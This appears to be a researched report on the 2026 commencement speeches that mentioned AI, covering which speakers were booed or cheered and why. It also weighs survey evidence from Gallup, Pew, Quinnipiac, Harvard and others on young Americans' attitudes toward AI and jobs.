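Wozniak told them that "AI is the big term today" and that it would take an hour to discuss properly. He then said that they all had AI, explaining that he meant "actual intelligence", and the crowd applauded. He said he had spent his life following people who were trying to build a brain, and joked that the engineers at one company had finally found a way that "takes nine months".

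The rest of the speech was mostly about how to live. WGVU News' *The Woz at GVSU* (2026) quotes him as saying that Apple's idea of "ease of use" meant the human was more important than the technology, so engineers had to do the extra work to make a product feel natural. He told graduates stuck in dull jobs to use their free time on their own ideas. His formula for life was H = S − F, or happiness equals smiles minus frowns. None of the published excerpts contains a prediction about AI and employment.

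Wozniak finished his last speech six days before the booing of Caulfield, the first that was widely reported, so he had no backlash at commencements to learn from and his audience had no viral clip to imitate. He seems to have made his joke because it was the kind he likes. It became popular later in May, when journalists used it to show what other speakers had done wrong. Frank Landymore, writing for Futurism, praised him for reading the room, and PC Gamer imagined the audience waiting with "preloaded boos", but both accounts get the order of events wrong.

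The university's president, Philomena Mantella, was sitting on stage. In the Miami Herald's *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention* (2026), she wrote that the arena "erupted" with "full-throated cheering from thousands of graduates". A single ceremony probably didn't have thousands of graduates, and she was describing a speaker at her own university, but the journalists who watched the video also heard cheers.

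Mantella's explanation of the cheering is less convincing. She argued that AI replaces "labor", meaning routine tasks, but makes "talent", such as judgment and ethical reasoning, more valuable. She said Wozniak understood this and the booed speakers didn't. But Huang's distinction between task and purpose is nearly the same idea, and Borchetta had told his graduates that nobody could automate their taste. Mantella also gave no evidence for her claim that AI was not developing these human abilities. A simpler explanation is that Wozniak complimented the graduates by comparing them favorably with AI, and that he was funny. They learned no more about the job market from him than Caulfield's audience did from Caulfield, but he hadn't claimed to inform them about it.

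### Ronny Chieng at Harvard

The comedian Ronny Chieng, a host of the satirical news program The Daily Show, was openly hostile to AI. He spoke on Wednesday, May 27, at Harvard's Class Day, a celebration for graduating seniors held the day before commencement. The university's announcement, Harvard Gazette's *Ronny Chieng named Class Day speaker* (2026), gives that date, and two reports of the event agree on the day. General (2026), in *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard*, incorrectly put the speech on a Tuesday.

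Chieng spoke to Harvard College's graduating class and their friends and families. The class chooses its own Class Day speaker, and Charisma Chen, the first marshal of its committee, said they wanted his "incisive comedic take on current events". None of the speakers booed that month had been chosen this way by students, though students at Marquette had a small part in approving Duffey's honorary degree.

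Chieng opened his remarks on AI by cursing it three times in a row, and the crowd responded with "a roar of approval", according to Harvard Magazine's *Ronny Chieng Tells Harvard to ‘Destroy AI’ as Graduates Cheer* (2026). He said respected speakers around the country were telling graduates to master AI. "I'm glad you agree," he told the crowd, and gave them a different task: "the mission of your generation is to destroy AI, kill it." Unlike Wozniak, he was plainly responding to the other speeches that season.

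Chieng did not mean it literally. He acknowledged that AI might lead to breakthroughs in medicine and physics, and told anyone using it for that purpose that "you're not the problem". He was worried about "cognitive debt", the idea that people who let a chatbot do their thinking gradually become worse at it. Harvard Gazette's *Funny but serious, Chieng issues an AI warning to grads* (2026) reports that he took the term from *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that linked it to overreliance on language models.

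Much of the speech was stand-up. Chieng said AI had told him that Harvard had a $56.9 billion endowment while its graduate student union was on strike for $25 an hour, and asked how bad the hallucinations were going to get. He mocked people who boast that AI can read and answer their emails. "You know who else can do that? Me," he said. He said a friend had used AI to summarize a book called *Buddhism Made Simple* in ten seconds and had not reached enlightenment.

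That last joke contains Chieng's main argument, that a summary gives you a book's conclusions, but the point of reading a book on Buddhism is what happens to you while you read it. He said the same was true of his own work, and that the best part was solving the puzzle of a joke and feeling proud of "having accomplished a difficult thing". "The creating is the fun part," he said. Max Pascual, the fine arts graduate at UCF, had made the same point more seriously about artists and their labor.

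The A.V. Club's *The Daily Show's Ronny Chieng finally finds AI commencement speech* called him "only half-joking", which seems right. His call to destroy AI was a comic exaggeration, but his warning against letting it replace learning and creative work was serious and fairly moderate. A professor who allowed AI in the laboratory but banned it from essays would agree with most of that warning. Chieng expected people with mastery to compete against people faking it, and he trusted the seniors to put in the work.

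Chieng had less to offer graduates who were struggling to find paid work. He advised the seniors to follow their passion and not to chase money. An illustrator who loves drawing can still lose a commission because the customer doesn't care who made the picture. Harvard graduates probably worry about this less than most. General noted that Silicon Valley companies still recruit heavily at Harvard.

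Harvard Magazine, the Gazette and General all describe laughter or loud applause, but it is less clear what people were cheering for. A crowd that has invited a comedian will usually enjoy hearing him swear on a formal occasion, and plenty of those who cheered had presumably used a chatbot that week. Still, they seem to have needed no persuading, since they roared when he cursed AI, before he had exempted medicine or explained himself.

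### Sundar Pichai at Stanford

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, had more warning than anyone else. Before he spoke at Stanford University on June 14, he signaled for weeks that he would avoid talking about AI, according to PPC Land (2026). When the hosts of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork asked him in May how he would handle boos, he said that the graduates would both drive technological progress and have to deal with its effects, and that "we have to be very mindful of that."

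Pichai kept his word and left AI out of his speech, apart from a joke. Pichai (2026), in *‘Set your heart ablaze,’ Sundar Pichai tells the Class of 2026*, said that people had all been giving him the same advice about what not to say, and that this would be hard because "it is the last two letters of my last name". He said the topic was "truly immaterial" to what he wanted to share, because the most lasting advice was "technology agnostic".

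That may be sincere, but it is probably not the whole reason. Much of the speech was about technology, including Gmail's launch, the building of the Chrome browser and the women he had met in rural India who were using Android phones to learn trades. He could have included AI too, and he had just told the audience that people had advised him against it. He was willing to discuss it elsewhere, telling The Stanford Daily (*Google CEO addresses graduates amid student walkout*, 2026) that AI tools were "empowering people to do more meaningful work" by taking over some of the repetitive parts of their jobs. Similar remarks had drawn boos at several other ceremonies that spring.

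Pichai gave the graduates three rules for making decisions: choose optimism, work on hard things, and, when all else is equal, do what excites you. He told them about skipping class for the first time to drive to Las Vegas with a friend, and about his disappointment at finding California's hills brown until his host called them golden. He said that few decisions are make-or-break, that a first job out of college isn't one of them, and that people can't choose the world they graduate into, only how they frame it. Schmidt and Borchetta had given similar advice about adapting to change, but Pichai illustrated his with drought and cold ocean water, and no report mentions anyone booing that line.

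Many students booed while Stanford's president, Jonathan Levin, was introducing Pichai, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google CEO booed at Stanford commencement over Israel contract*. When Pichai came on, a group of graduates stood up and left the stadium with Palestinian flags, blowing whistles and chanting "Free, free Palestine". Pichai kept speaking as they marched out, saying, "What I see in front of me is how graduations should be."

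The organizers claimed that hundreds had taken part in the walkout. The Stanford Daily estimated 100 to 200, and SFGate about 200. A reporter for The Information counted "well over 100", according to Gizmodo's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai Was Protested During His Stanford Commencement Speech*. Stanford had about 6,000 graduates that year. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 3,600 of them attended the ceremony, in a crowd of more than 20,000. If 100 to 200 left, they made up about 3 to 6 percent of the graduates present. The Jerusalem Post reported that the vast majority stayed in their seats.

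The protesters mainly objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract for cloud computing and AI services that Israel signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. They argued that Google was helping a government they accused of genocide in Gaza, and they also objected to Google's work for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Amanda Campos, a graduate who helped organize the walkout, said that the whole company was "profiting from war and genocide and ICE brutality" under Pichai's direction. Stanford's chapter of Students for Justice in Palestine organized the protest with No Tech for Apartheid, a group of current and former Google and Amazon workers. Those who walked out held a "People's Commencement" among the trees outside the stadium, where the activist Mahmoud Khalil spoke about his detention by ICE in 2025.

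Pichai told The Stanford Daily that Google provides "standard tools" that are "available to everyone to use", and that he was glad students could express their concerns peacefully. A company that sells computing to millions of customers can't watch everything they do with it, but Nimbus is a large contract with one government. The protesters were objecting to Google's decision to sign it, which his answer didn't address.

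The dispute was partly about AI. Critics of Nimbus say it includes AI for facial recognition and for tracking objects, according to Bove (2026) in *Hundreds of Stanford students walked out of their grad ceremony to protest*. Morgan (2026), in *Stanford Students Walk Out of Graduation Ceremony in Protest*, reported that one graduate carried a sign that read "ICE Spies With Google AI". The organizers' statement also said students could no longer be "allured" by talk of money or "rapidly expanding AI". Pichai could not have avoided these objections by changing his speech, because they were about how governments use AI against people, whereas graduates in Florida described a fear of losing work.

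The Stanford students had pledged weeks ahead to walk out, as Stanciuc reported, and similar numbers had left the university's ceremonies in 2024 and 2025 in support of the Palestinians. Most of them would probably have left in 2026 whatever Pichai had said about AI. Some people still assumed the walkout was about AI. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla attacked "the stupidity of these Stanford students" for walking out on what he called the greatest opportunity ever for human equality, by which he seems to have meant AI.

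## What set off the boos: the ceremonies compared

Nine ceremonies between May 1 and June 14, the last of them Stanford's, either included AI in the program or conspicuously left it out. Crowds booed six of the nine speakers, though the Stanford protesters were angry about Google's work for Israel and the Glendale crowd was angry about a broken name reader.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | What the speaker said about AI | Protest planned beforehand | Reaction |
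|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1–2 | Steve Wozniak, Grand Valley State | All fields, over three ceremonies | Graduates have "actual intelligence" | None reported | Cheers |
| May 8 | Gloria Caulfield, Central Florida | Arts, humanities, communication and media | AI is the next industrial revolution | None reported | Loud boos, but cheers for life before AI |
| May 9 | Scott Borchetta, Middle Tennessee State | Education, business and media | AI is rewriting music production, so make it work for you | None reported | Boos, louder after "Deal with it" |
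| May 9 | Chris Duffey, Marquette | Undergraduates in all fields | People must decide what innovation should do | Petition to replace him | Mild boos |
| May 10 | Jensen Huang, Carnegie Mellon | All fields, with many in computing | AI will change every industry but probably not replace graduates | None reported | Applause |
| May 15 | Tiffany Hernandez, Glendale | Community college graduates | A new AI system was reading the names | None reported | Boos |
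| May 15 | Eric Schmidt, Arizona | All fields | AI will touch every profession | Petition and calls to boo, over his conduct | Boos from the start, louder when he discussed AI |
| May 27 | Ronny Chieng, Harvard | College seniors | "Destroy AI", except in uses like medicine | None reported | Loud cheers |
| June 14 | Sundar Pichai, Stanford | All fields | A joke about not mentioning it | Walkout over Project Nimbus | Boos and a walkout, then a mostly friendly hearing |

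No two of these ceremonies differed in only one respect, so comparing them can't isolate a cause the way an experiment would. But a single case can be strong evidence against an overly broad explanation.

### What the speakers said

The mention of AI alone does not explain the boos. Wozniak and Chieng both got cheers for talking about AI, and so did Huang, who praised it. Even the crowds that booed did not object to every mention. Caulfield's audience cheered when she recalled life before AI, and no account describes boos when Borchetta said that AI would not change the value of good storytelling. Arizona comes closest to a crowd that booed any mention of AI. Axios' *Grads boo AI at commencement ceremonies* (2026) reports that the boos there grew every time Schmidt mentioned the subject.

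Other speeches also count against this explanation. Ed Bastian, the chief executive of Delta Air Lines, told graduates at Emory University that he had tried drafting his speech with AI but discarded the result because it lacked "soul" and warmth. Plagiarism Today describes a positive response from students and families. On May 17, two days after Schmidt spoke, the president of Tufts University picked apart a passage written by Claude. The university's transcript, Kumar (2026), *President Sunil Kumar Addresses the Class of 2026 at the Commencement Ceremony*, marks laughter. The transcript may omit boos, but the laughter it records is probably real.

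The claim that AI is inevitable explains the boos somewhat better. The loudest boos in Arizona came when Schmidt said that AI would reach even graduates who didn't care about science. Defector's *Wow! America’s Graduating Seniors Really Fucking Hate AI!* (2026) argued that the booed speakers were selling AI "solely on its future omnipresence" and not on anything it did for ordinary people. That is unfair to Schmidt, who talked about antibiotics and cancer treatments, but it describes what many people seem to have heard.

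This explanation fits Borchetta's speech less well. He made the claim most bluntly, with his line about the genie, but the boos came later, when he said that AI was rewriting production, work that some of his audience had trained to do. The claim doesn't appear in Duffey's published remarks. Huang was applauded even though he made the claim as strongly as Schmidt did.

The same forecast probably means different things to different audiences. On hearing that AI will change every industry, a robotics graduate may think of job offers, while an illustrator may expect customers to stop paying for illustrations. Being told that nobody can prevent this makes the news worse for the illustrator.

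### Who was listening and who was speaking

That suggests the graduates' field of study mattered. Central Florida is the clearest example, since Caulfield spoke only to graduates in the arts, humanities, communication and media. Middle Tennessee State is less clear, because Borchetta's afternoon audience combined graduates of his own media college with those in business and education, and nobody has established which of them booed. According to MTSU News (2026), the liberal arts graduates had their ceremony that morning and the basic and applied sciences graduates had theirs the day before. Arizona and Marquette combined graduates from all fields.

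Technical training did not always make graduates friendly to AI. Gigi Martin, who objected to Duffey at Marquette, was graduating in computer science. The best test would have been at Central Florida, where Peter Lee of Microsoft addressed the engineering and computer science graduates a day after Caulfield spoke, but the coverage of her speech doesn't include what he said about AI or how they reacted.

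Job prospects may explain Huang's welcome better than field of study does. Dave Lee reports in The Royal Gazette that Carnegie Mellon alumni typically earn more than $100,000 in the first five years after graduating, and Central Florida alumni earn about half that. These figures cover whole universities, so they may overstate what Caulfield's arts graduates could expect. Lee also reports "big cheers" when Huang said that AI had started at Carnegie Mellon. This gave the whole audience, including arts graduates, a share of the credit for AI before Huang told them what it would do to their careers.

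But Harvard graduates also have good prospects, and they roared when Chieng cursed AI. Good prospects may make graduates more willing to hear AI praised, even if they don't like it.

The speaker's identity explains why the booing started at Arizona and Marquette, before Schmidt or Duffey had said much. It doesn't explain Glendale, where Hernandez was a community college president with a technical problem. Wealth alone explains even less, since Huang, Wozniak and Bastian had all founded or led enormous companies. Caulfield's long passage on Jeff Bezos irritated some of her audience, but they didn't boo until she brought up AI. Borchetta told the media graduates that many of them were leaving "with my name on your degree", which might have annoyed a crowd that resented rich donors, but MTSU Sidelines reports no boos at that line.

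Praise of AI may have sounded more like a sales pitch when it came from executives, as Olivia Malone thought Schmidt's did. But Huang had a larger commercial interest in AI than any of the others.

### Whether the crowds copied each other

The Tennessee boos are the main evidence that the crowds were not imitating one another, because Borchetta spoke before the earliest dated copy of Caulfield's clip appeared. Central Florida had streamed its ceremony, so someone in Tennessee could have seen the boos in time, but it is unlikely that enough people had to set off a crowd. At Marquette, students had been complaining about Duffey since February.

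Arizona's graduates had plenty of time to see the Florida clip before their own ceremony. Know Your Meme (2026) calls it the main reference point for later, similar incidents. The site also reports that the original livestream drew 54,000 views in just under a month. A single post of the clip drew more than a hundred times as many within three days. Still, the student groups that called for boos were objecting to Schmidt's conduct, a reason that didn't depend on the Florida clip.

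If imitation were enough to cause the booing, crowds later in the season should have booed AI more, since they had seen more clips. No reports describe audiences at Tufts, Harvard or Stanford booing a remark about AI. But Kumar, Chieng and Pichai did not give speeches like Caulfield's, and Pichai plainly avoided giving one because of what had happened to her and Schmidt. The calmer ceremonies could mean that students were not copying each other, or that speakers had stopped giving them anything to boo.

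A combination of two factors explains the boos better than any single one: the speaker praised AI, and many of the graduates expected AI to leave them worse off. This accounts for Central Florida, Middle Tennessee State and much of the booing at Arizona, and it is consistent with Huang's reception. It only partly explains Marquette, where the main objection was to the choice of speaker, and it explains little about Glendale. Because this pattern was found after the fact in only nine cases, the 2027 graduations will be a better test of it.

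### The graduates' own reasons

Graduates at different ceremonies also gave different reasons. At Central Florida they talked mostly about jobs and creative work, with some anger at billionaires. At Marquette they talked about jobs, the environment and the value of a degree. Lee quotes an Instagram commenter who called Duffey's selection a slap in the face to "real authors, artists and writers".

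Malone, at Arizona, and Grace Reimer, at Glendale, both complained of mixed messages about using AI. Malone did not complain about jobs in her published remarks. The news accounts of Middle Tennessee State describe the booing in detail but include almost nothing about why people booed. Fear for jobs in music and media is a reasonable guess.

The most widespread complaint was about poor judgment. Dillon Delaney called Caulfield's speech "tone deaf". Wargo said the same of Marquette's choice, and Hollingsworth and Gecker report that Malone felt the same about Schmidt's topic. People can find a speech tone-deaf for different reasons, which may explain how a crowd with several grievances booed together.

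Some of the reasons in news reports came from students who had not attended any of these ceremonies. Kareen Gill, a political science graduate of American University, told NPR that she was seeing fewer internships and entry-level jobs such as answering phones. She also said AI was making billionaires richer and damaging the environment. Maggie Simmons, the Denver student who said she would have booed, worried about harm to Black and minority communities. Their comments show that students elsewhere sympathized with the booing, but they can't explain why a crowd in Orlando or Tucson booed.

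### How many speeches drew boos

The New York Post counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard about AI. Four of the speeches described here, by Caulfield, Borchetta, Duffey and Schmidt, drew boos at least partly over AI. That is 16 percent of 25, or 12 percent without Duffey, who was booed only mildly. Both figures exclude Glendale because Hernandez was explaining a fault, not giving a speech about AI.

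Both numbers in that fraction are probably too low. AllSides' *College Students 'Boo' Graduation Speeches Mentioning AI* (2026) counted "at least three" booed speeches by May 20. NPR and Plagiarism Today covered the same three that day, and only Hollingsworth and Gecker added Marquette. Three of the four roundups therefore missed or left out mild booing at Marquette, a large university whose speaker was already controversial. Similar booing at a small college could easily have gone unreported. Loud booing is less likely to have been missed, because by then reporters across the country were looking for it.

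The count of speeches that mentioned AI is probably much less accurate, because a speaker who mentions AI and gets polite applause isn't news. Alan McKim, the founder of the waste company Clean Harbors, told Northeastern's graduates that their character would matter more than their code. Ben Sherwood, who runs The Daily Beast, told graduate students at Loyola Marymount University that machines "cannot live a human life", according to LMU Newsroom (2026). Both speeches got far less attention than Caulfield's.

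Nobody seems to have published a fuller count, so the rate can only be estimated roughly. Keith Whittington found announced speakers at nearly 500 colleges in 2017. If there were 500 speeches in 2026 and one in five mentioned AI, the four booed speeches would be 4 percent of those 100. For crowds to have booed 25 of those 100, reporters would have had to miss 21 cases. If half of the 500 speeches mentioned AI, the share booed would be 1.6 percent. The true rate is unknown, but it was probably low. The rate for speakers who praised AI at length would be higher, because the total includes people like Sherwood who gave the audience little to object to.

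Viral clips give the opposite impression because people share them for the booing, so someone who watched three clips in May saw three crowds boo. Even Plagiarism Today, a careful observer, was affected. It warned its readers that these were "just a handful of anecdotes", but it also presented Bastian's speech as the only one that mentioned AI and got a positive response, although audiences had applauded Wozniak and Huang well before the article appeared on May 20.

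### What a recording of booing can show

It is also hard to tell how many people in a crowd were booing, and accounts of the same moment at Central Florida differ. 404 Media put the number of booing graduates in the thousands. Mansharamani's *Artificial Intelligence Gets an "F"* described a sustained roar that kept getting louder, while Orlando Weekly called the episode brief.

Part of the difficulty is that loudness rises much more slowly than the number of people booing. If everyone boos equally loudly from the same distance, ten times as many people raise the level by 10 decibels, which most listeners hear as roughly twice as loud. If half the graduates at a ceremony booed instead of a tenth, five times as many people would sound only about 1.6 times as loud, a rise of 7 decibels, and a listener would have no recording of the smaller group for comparison.

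Real crowds are even harder to judge by their noise. A few loud people can drown out dozens of others, and a phone mainly records the people near it. A lectern microphone mainly picks up the speaker, which may be why Gizmodo could barely hear the boos in Tennessee that people in the arena noticed. Boos can come from relatives as well as graduates. People who stay quiet may agree with the speaker, dislike booing or have stopped listening.

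Estimates of the Stanford walkout differed, even though a walkout is easier to measure than booing because people can see who leaves. Gazetteer SF's *Even Stanford grads are angry at the system* (2026) reported "several hundred" people leaving, well above the student newspaper's estimate.

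## What surveys show about young Americans and AI

Surveys can measure opinion much better than a recording of a crowd, but only if the pollster controls who answers. After Caulfield's speech, the Orlando television station News 6 ran an Instagram poll in which about 88 percent of respondents chose "get it out of here" and 12 percent supported AI. The station presented this as a sign of "mixed feelings about AI among young people", although a large majority had voted against AI. It did not report how many people voted or how old they were.

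People who hated AI had more reason to vote. If the station's audience was evenly divided, opponents could have produced that result by being about seven times as likely to vote as supporters. More votes would not have corrected this bias, because the extra voters would also have been self-selected. The two answer choices also poorly represented respondents who told the station that AI could be helpful in moderation.

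Better surveys draw people at random from lists of addresses or phone numbers. The main surveys that reporters cited in May did this, but all of them ended before Caulfield spoke, so they can help explain the booing but can't measure its effect.

### Gallup on anger and excitement

Hollingsworth and Gecker cited a Gallup poll showing that members of Gen Z had become angrier about AI. Gallup published the results in April in *The AI Paradox* (2026). The report's sponsors were the Walton Family Foundation, which funds education projects, and GSV Ventures, which invests in education companies. Gallup surveyed 1,572 people aged 14 to 29 online between February 24 and March 4, about two months before the first boos.

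Gallup asked how much young people agreed with the statement "Artificial intelligence makes me ...", completed with five different emotions. The share who said it made them angry rose from 22 percent in 2025 to 31 percent, while excitement fell from 36 percent to 22 percent and hope from 27 percent to 18 percent. Curiosity was the most common feeling, at 49 percent, followed by anxiety, which held steady at 42 percent. The margin of error for the whole sample was 3.6 points, so the changes in anger, excitement and hope are too large to be explained by sampling error.

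Young Americans were using AI about as much as they had a year earlier. Some 22 percent used it daily and another 29 percent weekly, while 19 percent never used it. The Walton Family Foundation (2026) announced that weekly use had grown by four points in a year, but Gallup called it essentially unchanged, since a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The survey is also only partly about people of graduating age, because 656 of the respondents were still at school. The adults seem to have been warier of AI. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 83 percent of them thought AI designed to finish tasks faster would probably make learning harder, compared with 74 percent of the schoolchildren. The adults were also less likely to use AI at least weekly (48 percent, compared with 56 percent of the schoolchildren).

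Gallup did not ask respondents why they were angry, but its education researcher Zach Hrynowski suggested that worse prospects for entry-level workers might be the reason, according to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026). Some of the other survey answers support him. Among respondents with jobs, 48 percent thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37 percent a year earlier, and only 15 percent thought the opposite. But 42 percent of all respondents expected AI to hurt their critical thinking, and 38 percent expected it to hurt their creativity. Max Pascual's objection at UCF, that generative AI misses the point of making art, is closer to those worries than to concerns about hiring.

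### Harvard's poll and the "70 percent" of students

Hollingsworth and Gecker also wrote that about 70 percent of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, citing a 2025 poll by Harvard's Institute of Politics. Harvard published a figure of 59 percent. For the institute's *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 between November 3 and 7, 2025. Harvard undergraduates organized the poll under a professional director.

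The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans’ Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025) asked how much of a threat AI, immigration and outsourcing each posed "to your job prospects". For AI, 26 percent of respondents saw a major threat, 33 percent a minor one and 23 percent none, while 16 percent didn't know. The headline figure of 59 percent combines major and minor threats, so it doesn't distinguish people who thought AI might be a slight nuisance in a job search from those who expected it to end a career. Even so, more people saw a threat in AI than in outsourcing (48 percent) or immigration (31 percent).

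The two percentages can both be right because they describe different groups. About 35 percent of Harvard's respondents were attending a two-year or four-year college or a graduate or professional school. If 70 percent of those students saw AI as a threat, an overall figure of 59 percent would mean that about 53 percent of the other respondents did too, which is plausible.

Some caution is still warranted because Harvard's report and table of results give no separate student figure for the question about whether AI is a threat. They do give one for a similar question, about whether AI would create opportunities "for you" or take them away. On that question, 45 percent of college students expected to lose opportunities, compared with 42 percent of young people without degrees, so a 17-point gap on the threat question would be surprisingly large. The poll also included only 324 students at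 four-year colleges, so a figure for them alone would have a margin of error of at least five points. The 59 percent figure is the better one for young people in general.

Some later coverage also misdated the 70 percent figure. In late April, a Fortune (2026) news story correctly attributed it to the 2025 poll. By mid-June, Fortune (2026) was attributing it to "a separate April survey", probably because somebody mistook the date of the story for the date of the poll. A reader in June could have thought that students had become alarmed that spring, when they had answered the question the previous November.

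### Whether the young are more negative than their elders

After the boos, Chetan Jaiswal, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University in Connecticut, told NPR that Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation about jobs even though it knew AI best. He had worked on the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which live interviewers phoned 1,397 adults between March 19 and 23. They asked whether advances in AI were likely to decrease, increase or make little difference to "the number of job opportunities for people". Among Gen Z adults, born from 1997 to 2008, 81 percent expected a decrease, compared with 71 percent of millennials and 66 percent of baby boomers.

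On most other questions in the same poll, Gen Z adults answered much like adults in general. They were just as likely to say that AI would do more harm than good in daily life, and slightly less likely to be concerned about AI overall. Twenty-six percent were "not excited at all" about AI, compared with 33 percent of all adults.

Two other surveys asked adults of every age about both jobs and AI in general. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a survey that Gallup ran with Bentley University. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28. The table compares young adults with all adults, including the young.

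| Survey | Answer | Under 30 or Gen Z | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will decrease job opportunities | 81% | 70% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% | 55% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% | 80% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI may make my own job obsolete (workers only) | 26% | 30% |
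| Gallup, with Bentley | AI does more harm than good | 47% | 39% |
| Gallup, with Bentley | AI will reduce U.S. jobs within 10 years | 75% | 79% |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 55% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer U.S. jobs within 20 years | 73% | 71% |

The popular claim that Gen Z is especially worried about jobs rests mainly on Quinnipiac's survey. In the Gallup and Pew Research Center surveys, young adults were about as pessimistic as everyone else. Part of the difference may be due to chance, because Quinnipiac's margin of error is 3.3 points for its whole sample and well above that for Gen Z alone. The wording probably matters too. Gallup and Pew asked about the total number of American jobs over the next 10 or 20 years, whereas Quinnipiac asked about "opportunities". If a company keeps its staff but stops hiring beginners,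 opportunities shrink even though the number of jobs stays the same, and people in their early twenties are the most likely to notice.

Although 81 percent of Gen Z expected fewer opportunities, only about a quarter of its workers feared for their own jobs. The difference may partly reflect who was asked, since the Quinnipiac University Poll put the second question only to people with jobs, which left out graduates who were still looking. A young person waiting tables may also feel safe from AI in that job but worry about the career they expected to have afterward. Only 21 percent of employed Gen Z adults said they used AI at work, compared with 32 percent of all workers.

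Young adults were clearly more negative on some subjects. Gen Z adults opposed letting the military use AI to select targets by 69 percent to 24 percent, compared with 51 to 36 among all adults. They also opposed its use in military surveillance, while adults overall were evenly split. These military uses are closer to what the Stanford protesters objected to than hiring is. Earlier Pew Research Center research found that adults under 30 were the most likely to think AI would be bad for society and for themselves.

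On other questions, young adults were more relaxed about AI than older ones. In a poll for The Economist from May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found them more likely to believe that AI would bring economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to worry that it would replace jobs they depended on. In a second YouGov (2026) poll, taken from May 29 to June 1, 28 percent of adults under 45 said the pace of AI's development was about right, compared with 18 percent of those 45 and older, although majorities of every age group thought it was too fast.

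An NBC News poll in early 2026 found that 26 percent of registered voters felt positive about AI and 46 percent felt negative. The poll is useful evidence about the electorate but weak evidence about graduates, because it combined voters of all ages and excluded many young people who weren't registered. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' survey, 28 percent of people aged 18 to 29 said they were not registered, and another 5 percent didn't know.

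Concern about AI had risen faster among young Americans than among their parents, though in 2026 the young were not consistently more hostile to it. In 2021, 31 percent of adults under 30 told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about AI, the lowest share of any age group. That share rose to 39 percent by 2024 and 55 percent by June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it peaked at 59 percent in 2023 and then fell to 47 percent. A speaker who still expected young people to be the age group most sympathetic to AI was a few years out of date.

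### What changed after May

Pew Research Center's June survey is the best evidence on young people's views after the boos. In it, 55 percent of respondents under 30 said they were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 47 percent in 2025. This was the first majority Pew had recorded for that age group. The share expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 percent to 73 percent over two years.

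Both comparisons start long before the speeches, so they can't show how much of the change came afterward. Gallup had already found anger rising and excitement falling among Gen Z by early March, so the graduates probably felt much of this before their ceremonies. Watching the clips may also have made some people more negative, but finding out would have required asking the same question in April and again in June, and none of these pollsters did.

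The Bentley survey shows a similar shift. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults aged 18 to 29 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 percent to 47 percent, the largest increase of any age group. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 percent to 20 percent, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 percent to 41 percent. Gallup's article gives no month for the survey, so it can't be dated to before or after the speeches. But the loss of trust makes it easier to understand why graduates were impatient with executives, including some who were not selling AI.

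In August, Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reported that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer had replaced them with AI. Axios noted that research pointed to a smaller share of actual losses. The wording helps to explain the gap, because thirty friends of one laid-off designer could all truthfully answer yes. People may also be wrong about why a friend lost a job. The figure is better evidence of what young people were hearing from each other than of how many had lost work.

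AP-NORC, the polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) on October 8. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers.

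These figures cover all adults, so they don't show whether young people's views had changed again since June. YouGov had found 71 percent saying "too fast" in May, but the seven-point difference is weak evidence that the public had calmed down, because the two organizations recruit their respondents differently.

### Differences by sex and field of study

Women were more negative about AI than men in nearly every survey that published the split. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' poll, 48 percent of young women and 40 percent of young men expected AI to take away more opportunities than it created. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, which covered adults of all ages, 61 percent of women and 49 percent of men expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. There was no such gap between Gen Z and the general public on that question. Among employed adults, 39 percent of women and 23 percent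 of men worried that AI would make their jobs obsolete.

Gallup found that Gen Z men and boys were much less likely than women and girls to think AI would very probably make learning harder, but only slightly more likely to use it at least weekly (54 percent compared with 50 percent). Weekly use varied more by race, with 57 percent of Black respondents and about 60 percent of Asian respondents using AI weekly, compared with 47 percent of white respondents.

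There is less evidence on how views differ by field of study, though reporters often explained the booing in Orlando by the graduates' majors. A survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, which works on higher education, found that roughly 42 percent of bachelor's degree students had reconsidered their major because of AI, Fortune reported in April. According to the same story, uncertainty about majors seemed greatest in technology and vocational subjects, not in the arts.

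That doesn't fit the idea that engineers welcomed AI and artists feared it. A programming student may like AI and use it every day, yet be very worried about its effect on programming jobs. An art student may be no more worried about work but dislike AI itself. A survey question about changing majors would detect the programmer's worry but not the art student's dislike, which a speech praising AI might provoke at once.

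### Using AI and resenting it

The charge of inconsistency, made in the headline of Rogelberg's article, is based on how much students use AI, sometimes to cheat. The Lumina-Gallup survey found that 57 percent of American college students used AI in their coursework weekly and 20 percent used it daily. The argument is that students should have stopped using AI if it is as bad as the boos implied.

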